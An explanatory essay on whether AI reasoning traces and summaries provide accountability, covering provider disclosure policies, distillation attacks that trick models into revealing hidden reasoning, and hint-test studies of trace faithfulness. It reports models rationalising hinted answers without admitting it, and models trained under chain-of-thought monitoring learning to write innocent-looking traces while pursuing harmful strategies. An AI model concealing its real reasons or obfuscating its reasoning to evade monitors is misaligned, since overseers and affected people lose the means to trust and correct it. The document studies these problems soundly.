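# Displayed AI reasoning as accountability: user trust, legal explanation and liability

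## What is displayed reasoning, and what does accountability ask of it?

Displayed reasoning is text that an AI system shows its users as the reasoning behind an answer. Most of it comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate text before a final answer. Someone who asks such a system to check a contract or assess a loan application may see several paragraphs of apparent working above the result, or a one-line reason beside it. People and institutions often have to give reasons for decisions that affect others, and displayed reasoning seems to let AI systems do the same. Whether it actually does depends on what kind of text it is and on what accountability requires.

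### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far, including what it has already written, to compute which token is likely to come next, and then adds one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model can first write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13. That 13 is then part of its input when it adds the three sides to get 30.

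This intermediate text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Users of earlier models could get one by adding "think step by step" to a question. Reasoning models are trained to write one, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave an early version, R1-Zero, a template with one slot for a reasoning process and another for the answer. For each question, they sampled sixteen attempts, scored them, and adjusted the model towards those that beat the group's average. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the text kept to the format, and did not depend on what the reasoning contained. During training, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer. In one trace, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait,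 wait. Wait." and goes back to the start of the problem.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, accepting slightly worse performance in exchange for text that people preferred. The company rewarded R1's traces for leading to right answers, for being readable and, late in training, for being harmless. None of these rewards was for accurately reporting how the model reached its answer, and traces can omit what led to that answer.

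### What reaches the reader

A raw trace is the reasoning trace exactly as the model generated it. Some providers, the companies that develop the models, keep the raw trace from everyone else, which makes it hidden reasoning. They may instead offer a reasoning summary, a shorter rewriting of the trace. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample response to the question "What is the capital of France?" It has a four-sentence summary, which includes the words "I want to keep it brief and to the point", followed by a six-word answer.

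"Displayed reasoning" covers whatever reasoning the user sees, whether the raw trace or a summary of it. A summary written in the first person may not come from the model that answered. In Anthropic's system, according to the company's guide *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary and the answering model never receives it, so the summary cannot have influenced the answer. The summary describes the trace, which is at best a partial account of the computation, so a factor that affected the answer can be missing from the trace or lost in the summary.

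A post-hoc explanation is an account of an answer given after the answer, typically because a user has asked "why?" Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this question just starts another run of the model. The model has the conversation but no record of the computation behind its earlier answer, so it generates new text in the form of a justification. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. He accepts that such texts may be correct and that they can help users think critically about an answer, but he objects to presenting them as reports of how the model produced the answer.

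A reasoning model produces a trace that could help it do better, but it often cannot consult that trace later. In the sample conversation in OpenAI's guide, the system carries the questions and answers forward from one turn to the next but discards the reasoning.

Timing therefore distinguishes a trace from a post-hoc explanation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) covers explanations given both before and after the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) likewise examines the reasoning that precedes a model's verdict separately from the justification that follows it. Text that precedes the answer can affect it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did, because the answer may have been determined before the model produced any of the text.

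### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it states which factors produced the answer and how. Suppose a mail filter blocks every message containing the word "lottery", and its notice reads "blocked: contains 'lottery'". The notice is faithful even if the rule is a poor one.

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a student copies "30 cm" from a neighbour and then writes out Pythagoras's theorem above it. The working is plausible because it convinces the teacher, but it is not faithful because the student did not use it to get the answer.

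Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe what can go wrong when people mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. A judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers who ask people to rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

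Faithfulness is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require an account of every calculation. Any explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and ask when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Barez and colleagues also accept that a trace may leave out most internal computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors relate.

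### What accountability requires

"Accountability" is often used loosely to mean openness or good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, so that one could check whether a given public body was subject to it. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement on the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but writers on algorithms now use his model widely, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes.

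Displayed reasoning can contribute most to the explaining. If it is faithful enough, it can give a forum information about how a particular output came about. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which examines record-keeping about algorithms, reads Bovens as allowing any record to support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. A stored trace could be such a record, but it would cover only part of the conduct at issue. A bank that uses a model has also chosen the model, what data to feed it and how far staff may overrule it, and a trace of one answer is unlikely to contain any of those decisions.

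Justifying a refusal is harder than explaining it. A bank explains a refusal by identifying what led to it, and justifies it by showing that this was an acceptable reason to refuse. A displayed text can contain an argument that the reason was acceptable, but the argument counts as the bank's justification only if the bank endorses it. A bank that shows customers a model's text with a warning that it may contain errors has not obviously endorsed the argument.

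The remaining elements, starting with the actor, lie outside the text. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, and a language model is neither. Somebody has to answer for the model's output, and the candidates may include the provider, the bank that bought the system and the employee who set its instructions. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One of his solutions is to hold the organisation as a whole to account without first working out which member did what. If anything, displayed reasoning in the first person makes the problem slightly worse, because it suggests that the "I" on the screen is accountable.

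The forum also has to be specific. It can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or even a journalist, but Bovens excludes explanations given at random to the general public. He also excludes cases where the actor is free to give any account it likes, or none. A provider that displays reasoning as a product feature, and can withdraw it at will, is under no obligation in this sense. Bovens does allow obligations to be informal or self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, so a company could be obliged to disclose reasoning without any law, but only if it committed itself to doing so.

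A chatbot can answer questions about its reasoning, unlike a printed statement of reasons, and this is probably the best argument that displayed reasoning does more than inform. Henselmans and colleagues build a test on this idea. They use one model as a judge to identify the type of argument another model has made, ask it the critical questions that such an argument invites, and score how well it defends itself. They assume that on contested moral questions, which have no answer key, being accountable means being open to challenge. A forum could learn a good deal from such an exchange, particularly if the defence fails. But the replies are themselves post-hoc explanations, with the weakness that Sarkar describes. The experimenters also had to paste the reasoning back into the conversation before questioning it, because a model typically cannot see its own earlier trace, and they could not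 test reasoning that the provider returned only in encrypted form. And a forum questioning a bank wants answers from the bank, which holds the files and can change the policy.

Judgement is by definition the forum's role. Consequences are the most disputed element. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who disagree, arguing that possible consequences separate being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". Fines count as consequences, but so do bad publicity and a forum's power to block or amend the decision. A trace that became public might lead to such consequences, but it can't impose them. Even without this requirement, a trace alone would not provide accountability, since the actor, the obligation and a forum able to ask questions would still have to come from elsewhere.

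Displayed reasoning can still be useful. Bovens similarly describes transparency as a very important precondition for accountability, because forums need information, but not as sufficient, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed. It is fairer to judge displayed reasoning by whether it gives a forum something it can use than to fault it for not being a forum itself.

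The model also leaves open where people affected by a decision belong. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats an algorithm's developers or operators as actors and regulators as the forum, and adds the public as a third party, whose claims often reach the actor through the courts. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct nearly always belongs to the forum and has the standing to demand an explanation. On either view, the actor may resist. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists compliance, partial change, deflection and outright refusal among the possible responses.

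### Ana's loan

An invented case shows how the pieces fit. Ana applies for a loan. The lender's reasoning model refuses her application, and the screen displays a single reason: "debt too high for income". Ana does have debts. What she cannot see is that the model often accepts the same application when it carries another postcode and nothing else differs. (Assume that repeated runs with her own postcode keep ending in refusal. How much the postcode matters is something one can calculate.)

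The text very likely persuades Ana, because it is short, fits what she knows about her finances, and gives a reason lenders use every day to refuse people. It may also persuade the lender's staff, who see a sensible reason next to a refusal and move on to the next file. But the text would be just as plausible if the postcode had never affected the decision.

The displayed reason may be true of Ana without accurately explaining the decision. Her debts may well be high for her income, yet her postcode made the difference between refusal and acceptance. Debt may still have mattered, for example if the model weighs both and refuses applicants with Ana's level of debt only in certain areas. The displayed reason would then be incomplete rather than invented, but by the standard of Barez and colleagues it would still not be faithful, because it leaves out a causally important factor. If it makes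 Ana or the lender confident that they know why the model refused her, they have false assurance, which is confidence that someone has explained or checked a decision when nobody has.

Ana might act on the displayed reason by paying down her debts and applying again, but a different form of reason would help her more. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling refused applicants what would have to be different for the outcome to change, such as how much higher an income would have been enough. Ana may also want to contest the refusal, which takes other information. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defines contestability as providing enough information for a person to demand that a decision be revoked. "Debt too high for income" meets that definition only if the lender has her figures wrong. The displayed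 reason would then be useful even if it were unfaithful, since it would prompt her to check the one number she can correct. If the figures are right, her best ground for a challenge is the postcode, but neither she nor a regulator reading the same screen has any reason to ask about it.

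## What do users see, and what are they told it is?

A line such as "debt too high for income" may reach Ana in four steps: the model writes a trace of its reasoning, the provider stores or encrypts it, another model condenses it, and the lender's software displays part of the result. Any of these steps could leave out the postcode. With the best-known American models, neither Ana nor the lender could find out which step did, because only the provider can read the original trace.

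### From o1 to an empty field

OpenAI withheld the raw trace when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Willison, a software developer, quoted the company's reasons in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. OpenAI also didn't want users to see an "unaligned" trace, meaning one it had not trained to follow its content policies. Willison was unhappy with the decision because he wants to be able to interpret the models he builds on.

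DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, displaying R1's raw trace and publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Anthropic's newest models leave the reasoning field empty unless the developer asks for a summary.

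The table shows what developers who build on these models receive in late 2026.

| Model | Reasoning text by default | On request | Who can read the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | None | Summary | The provider |
| Recent Claude models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | None | Summary | The provider |
| Gemini 3 family | None | Summary, sometimes empty | The provider |
| gpt-oss | Raw trace | – | Whoever runs the model |
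| DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace | – | Whoever runs the model |

The first two rows are based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, and the Gemini row is based on Google's *Gemini thinking*. The Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, describes the same arrangement but uses the later Gemini 3.8 Flash as its example. The table shows the defaults for developers, and the companies' own chat apps can differ. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes all three companies as showing users summaries.

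Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, whether R1 or a newer one, gets every token it generates, so the developer cannot withhold the trace. But most people use such models through someone else's product, whose operator can hide the trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI offers implementers of its own open-weight models the raw trace for analysis and safety research but tells them not to show it to end users. Palod and colleagues add that the readable "commentary" from these models is distinct from the trace and may be generated after the answer.

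If Ana's lender ran gpt-oss itself, she would see no more than she does now, but the lender would have the raw trace in its own files. That matters for accountability because the lender has to answer for the refusal.

### What each step can lose

A model may not write its reasoning down at all. If it never wrote the postcode down, even a complete raw trace would not reveal it. Recent Claude models determine for each request whether to write reasoning, and may skip it when the request looks simple. Google Cloud warns developers that Gemini may also answer without any. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that he expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor.

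When a model writes a trace, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI. All three companies charge for the whole trace, however much of it they return, and report its length. A lender can therefore know that a model wrote 4,000 tokens about Ana, and pay for them, without being able to read any of them.

The provider then stores or encrypts the trace, because the model may need it again. Anthropic sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, the software returns it with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue. OpenAI either keeps the reasoning on its own servers or, for customers who want nothing stored there, uses a similar encrypted copy. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming tool had saved on his computer,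 hoping to read the model's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature and no text, and notes that Anthropic holds the key.

The GPT-5.6 models and recent Claude models receive their reasoning traces from earlier turns by default, whereas older models generally lost them. If Ana asks a follow-up question, the model may have access to the original trace while she and the lender do not.

An encrypted copy is not much use as an archive either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models a block of reasoning works only in the account that created it, or in a linked one. An auditor who received the lender's file could not use a separate account even to have the model continue from the reasoning. OpenAI discards reasoning when it moves to another organisation or to a less capable model. Both companies also check whether anyone has edited the earlier conversation.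 If the auditor changed the postcode in Ana's application and resubmitted it with the old reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 would return an error or, if the developer had chosen that setting, continue without the reasoning. GPT-6.2 would drop the reasoning. The auditor could submit a fresh application, but that would produce a new trace without making the old one readable.

Summarising the trace loses more information. Suppose Ana's raw trace runs to several pages, nearly all of them about her debts, with one sentence on how often people in her postcode default. A competent summary would be about her debts and could leave out the postcode, even if nobody wanted to conceal it. The postcode sentence may have tipped the decision, but the model that writes the summary works from the text, which doesn't show which sentence mattered.

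Sometimes no summary arrives. In *Gemini thinking*, Google lists cases that return only an encrypted signature, including simple requests and some reasoning that involves images. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that they had requested summaries and got none. A reply giving the company's internal position called this "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request gave the model tools. Anthropic may also redact parts of a trace for safety, leaving an unreadable encrypted block.

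The text users see is not always reasoning. Recent Claude models can also write progress updates between uses of a tool, briefly noting what the model has found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching rather than as reasoning. But a developer who turns on summaries receives the updates and the summarised reasoning in the same format, so neither the developer nor the user can tell which is which.

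Finally, the lender decides what to put on the screen. It can show the summary, shorten it to one line, write its own line or leave the panel out. If Ana can type to the model, she could ask it for its reasoning, but on several Claude models Anthropic may refuse the request under the category "reasoning_extraction".

### Why providers hide the original

In 2026 the companies mostly talk about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning traces make especially good training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who, from early July, manipulated conversations so that its models would reproduce their hidden reasoning. They did not break the encryption. Anthropic describes a similar trick, in which a user edits the part of the conversation that precedes an encrypted block and gets Claude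 to decrypt the reasoning and print it. This is why both companies now check for edits.

They present the problem as a safety issue. A copied model can gain dangerous abilities, for instance in cyberattacks, without the original developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) has a section on protecting exact reasoning traces for the sake of cyber safety. Citing that document, O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract earlier reasoning in OpenAI's internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of data copiers harvest fell by around 90 to 99%.

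The safety argument may well be right, but it coincides with a commercial interest that OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to work out what an autonomous system has done. He concedes that reasoning traces are not completely reliable, but says they often contain the first sign that such a system is going wrong, so hiding them lets a bad process run longer.

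Other reasons for hiding a trace concern what it might contain. The gpt-oss guide warns of harmful content and of rules from the implementer's instructions to the model. Anthropic adds private information, which could leak if someone shared a transcript. These worries are sensible for a chatbot, but in a lending decision the implementer's rules may be exactly what Ana needs to see. If the lender has told the model to be stricter in certain areas, hiding the trace protects the lender from scrutiny by Ana, who has the best reason to ask about it.

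Readability is also a good reason to offer a summary. Few customers would read tens of thousands of tokens, and unpolished traces can be messy, as R1-Zero's were. Most people might use only the summary. But readability doesn't explain why nobody outside the company can have the original as well.

Monitoring is a better argument for secrecy, because a provider can leave traces unaltered if the public never sees them. Companies use other models to check traces for misbehaviour, which works only while the traces accurately reflect the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who made such monitoring part of the reward in training. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out the harmful strategy. A company that displays raw traces to the public has a strong incentive to make them presentable, and this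 may make them less reliable as evidence. DeepSeek rewarded R1's traces for readability and harmlessness, although nobody has shown that this made them less reliable.

This is a reason to keep raw traces off consumers' screens. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from auditors or regulators, who wouldn't need the text to be presentable. Currently, only the provider can inspect the original trace, although the lender owes Ana an answer. Demands for hidden traces in litigation are a separate matter.

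### How close is the summary to the original?

Anthropic states that summarising "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurement to support this. Outsiders can't easily check, because they would need both the summary and the original reasoning. Researchers who want to study summaries have to make their own. Palod and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini condense raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 to test how summaries affect users. These summaries may be better or worse than the providers' own.

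The best available evidence on what summaries leave out comes from OpenAI's work on copying models. According to O'Shei, the company trained some student models on exact traces and others on high-level summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks, and the students trained on exact traces did better. So the summaries left out something that mattered for reproducing the original model's ability, but this doesn't show that they leave out the factor that decided a particular case. A summary could drop a lot of useful detail about how to write code and still report correctly why a model refused a loan, or it could keep the coding detail and misreport the reason for the refusal.

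The value of a reasoning trace to people copying a model does not prove that the trace is faithful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, treats traces as a prime target because they "reflect how frontier AI models reason their way to a final output". But Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted traces performed about as well as models trained on correct ones, so a trace can evidently be good training material without being a true account of the reasoning.

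### What the companies call it

Anthropic and Google call the feature "thinking". OpenAI calls it "reasoning" and, in one sentence of its guide, puts "think" in quotation marks. Anthropic advises developers, "To see the model's reasoning, read the thinking blocks", but earlier in the same guide it explains that the text in those blocks is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Both statements make sense to a developer who reads the whole page, but a user sees only the panel, without that explanation.

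Google's wording varies between products. In its main developer guide, Google defines thought summaries as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts, but Google Cloud tells customers they can inspect "the full thinking process" in its Agent Studio. If Agent Studio shows no more than developers can get elsewhere, "full" is inaccurate.

The companies' researchers have been blunter. In 2025 a group at Anthropic published a paper called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The title is a plain warning, but people who use a product rarely read its maker's papers. By contrast, Google recommends in *Gemini thinking* that developers analyse thought summaries "to understand failures", and doesn't caution them that a summary may omit the cause of a failure. The advice is still reasonable if developers treat the summary as a source of leads to check.

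### How often researchers rely on traces

Researchers know this literature better than users do, so one might expect them to be more careful. To find out, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. They sorted the papers into five levels:

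- **Level 0:** The paper makes no claim that traces make a model interpretable.
- **Level 1:** It makes such a claim only as framing, for example with an adjective in the abstract.
- **Level 2:** It presents traces to people as explanations, but no method or argument depends on their being faithful.
- **Level 3:** Its method depends on the trace as an account of the model's computation, for example because the researchers diagnose errors by reading it.
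- **Level 4:** Its case for safety or deployment depends on the trace, for example because people are supposed to catch deception by reading it.

Levels 3 and 4 made up 18.6% and 3.1% of the papers. The central claims of these 217 papers (21.7% in total) would fail if the traces were unfaithful. Their monthly share did not fall over the period, even as evidence of unfaithful traces accumulated.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the papers. They gave it up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper and told it to identify which claims would become false if traces were proven not to reflect a model's computation. They assigned level 0 directly to papers that never used words such as "interpretable" or "transparent". To check the results, they classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80% of these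 papers, which is a fairly loose test on a five-level scale.

GPT-4o put ten of the hundred papers in level 3 or 4, the top two levels, when the human reader placed them lower. Most of the ten used traces inside a method, such as a signal in training, without claiming that the traces explained anything. In a random sample of a hundred, GPT-4o should place about 22 papers in the top two levels, so the human reader may have rejected nearly half of those placements. The true share is probably well below 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that belonged in those levels.

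In medicine, 14 of 35 papers (40%) fell into the top two levels, as did 14 of 37 on autonomous systems (38%) and 3 of 13 in law and finance (23%). Barez and colleagues ran further automated and manual checks for these fields and conclude that reliance on traces is more common where the stakes are high. The figures for medicine and autonomous systems support this conclusion, although the samples are small. The law and finance figure doesn't, because it is almost the same as the overall share, and with 13 papers a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 54%.

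The survey covers papers written up to mid-2025, so it offers little direct evidence about products in late 2026. The headline figure excludes level 2, the level closest to a product. At this level, another 15.2% of the papers presented traces to people as explanations without basing any method or argument on them. A lender that shows a model's reasoning beside a refusal does much the same. If the reasoning were unfaithful, the lender's software would still work, so nothing would alert the lender.

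## Does the displayed reasoning report what produced the answer?

Even a complete raw trace would not include Ana's postcode if the model had never written it down. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often models leave out something that influenced an answer. They mostly plant a known influence in a question and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning. Often it doesn't, but the rates vary enormously between studies, and some researchers dispute what an omission proves.

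### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. The first, causal relevance, requires each step to matter to the answer. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. The second, causal dependence, requires the answer to come only from the stated steps. If someone added the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to their triangle problem, a model could apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, then copy 32 from that line at the last step without saying so. The third, completeness, requires the trace to disclose every critical cause of the answer. The fourth, soundness, requires the reasoning to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

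Barez and colleagues call the four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second position makes more sense for accountability, since a faithful trace of a bad decision should show the bad reason.

For Ana, the condition most in doubt is completeness, because of the missing postcode.

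### Three ways to fail

The most serious failure occurs when the displayed reasoning rationalises an answer that came from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4. The researchers examined which internal features contributed to the output and found that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Barez and colleagues call such traces actively misleading because they describe a different process from the one the model used.

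A model can also correct an error without saying so. It might calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 cm, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and get the right perimeter. The written steps don't lead to that answer, but a careful reader can at least catch this failure because the lines contradict each other.

An unstated shortcut is harder to catch. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying. The model gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning traces can also leave out shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made nonsensical leaps in their traces on hard competition problems and still reached the correct solution. Barez and colleagues consider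 a trace that omits a shortcut incomplete rather than false, and think only studying the model's internals can expose the omission.

Ana cannot tell from her trace, which mentions only debt, whether it is a rationalisation or a true but incomplete account. It would be a rationalisation if the model refused her because of her postcode and then wrote about debt to justify the refusal, and true but incomplete if the model weighed both factors and left out the postcode.

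A model's trace can leave out something that affected the answer. One likely cause is that the model computes many things in parallel, while the trace is a single sequence of text and can describe only some of them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests a more practical cause. Statements in a trace usually help the model reach the answer, and naming an influence may not help, so the model doesn't name it. This fits how DeepSeek trained R1, since none of the rewards depended on disclosing influences.

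### How the hint test works

Most of the evidence comes from the hint test, which doesn't require access to a model's internals. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and trace.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Count the model as swayed only if its answer changed to the hinted option.
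4. For the swayed cases, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of swayed cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If a hint sways a model on 40 questions and the trace acknowledges it on 10 of them, the score is 25%. The researchers don't need to see inside the model to know that the hint mattered, because the answer changed when they added it. (Some answers would have changed anyway, which adds a little noise.)

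A low score shows that traces often omit something that mattered, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they report what produced the answer. As Barez and colleagues point out, a trace can mention the hint and still contain irrelevant steps or omit other causes.

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers define acknowledging a hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates traces that merely mention a hint from those in which at least one step uses it as a reason. A trace that notes the user suggested option C and then argues for C entirely on its merits only mentions the hint.

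### What the tests have found

In an early and influential 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers also studied training in which models learned to exploit hints for reward. According to Young, the models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases after this training. These figures are historical, since both models have successors.

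A larger study from January 2026, Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, covered 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate is lower than Chen's for Claude, but the two aren't directly comparable because Mehta counted every trial, whether or not the hint had swayed the model. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. This trial lowers the rate, even though the response left out nothing that had produced the answer.

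In Mehta's main experiment, models chose the hinted wrong option 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those cases, or 70%. But these figures include trials in which Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, and in those trials they always did. The rate without that instruction is presumably lower. Some of the 1,281 answers may also be ordinary mistakes, because Mehta counted any choice of the hinted option without checking what the model would have answered without the hint.

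Mehta also argues that the models omitted hints deliberately. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the ordinary trials, the models said they had noticed one in 99.4% of replies. This is weak evidence of deliberate omission because the question invites a yes, as Mehta acknowledges, and the reply is a post-hoc explanation. When Mehta told the models to check for hints in questions that contained none, they still reported one in 68.2% of trials. So instructing a model to disclose its influences is not an easy fix. In another of Mehta's experiments, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed misleading hints more often.

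Young tested twelve open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint swayed the answer. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two of the newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, had rates of 68.3% and 73.1%. The rate depended little on a model's size but heavily on the type of hint. Models acknowledged hints from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

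Young's results don't establish that traces have become more faithful since Chen's study, because R1 also scored higher when Young retested it, at 74.8% instead of 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more lenient, and the hosted model may have changed. Barez and colleagues report that Chua and Evans had found 59% for the same model. The table collects the results for R1.

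| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | What the study counted | Share mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials without special instructions, by word search | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Swayed cases | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Swayed cases | 59% |
| Young | Swayed cases, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young | Swayed cases, by word search and then a panel of three models | 94.8% |

The last two rows describe the same traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares the methods across all twelve models. Word search alone gave an overall score of 74.4%, and word search followed by the panel gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was instructed to check whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The methods disagreed most about the Stanford professor hint. Of the 2,034 traces in which that hint swayed the answer, 883 passed the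 word search and panel but failed with Sonnet, while only 2 did the reverse. Most of the 883 presumably mentioned the professor without treating his or her opinion as a reason.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by another. A provider could therefore choose a flattering score without falsifying anything. A buyer should ask how the testers defined a mention before comparing two products.

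Comparable figures for the leading closed models of 2026 are hard to get because outsiders see only summaries of the models' reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out.

Even with an open-weight model, the final answer can be much less informative than the trace. Young searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. If a company followed OpenAI's advice to hide this model's raw trace, its users would have seen no hint-related words in any of the cases where the hint swayed the model. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the trace, whatever it contains.

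Questioning a model afterwards may not reveal what its displayed reasoning left out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted reasons into models' reasoning traces, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of a response. The insertions changed the outputs, but the models mostly did not disclose the inserted reasons when questioned.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found that incidental details also shifted ratings in tasks such as hiring and medical triage, often without showing in the trace. These details are less artificial than planted hints, such as a note about what a Stanford professor thinks, which would not appear on a lender's form.

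### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the most developed case against reading the hint test this way in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that the test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete, as any readable account of a model's computation has to be. For example, a doctor might start looking for pneumonia because a colleague suggested it, and then find it on the X-ray. If she explains the diagnosis by the X-ray alone, her explanation is incomplete but not false.

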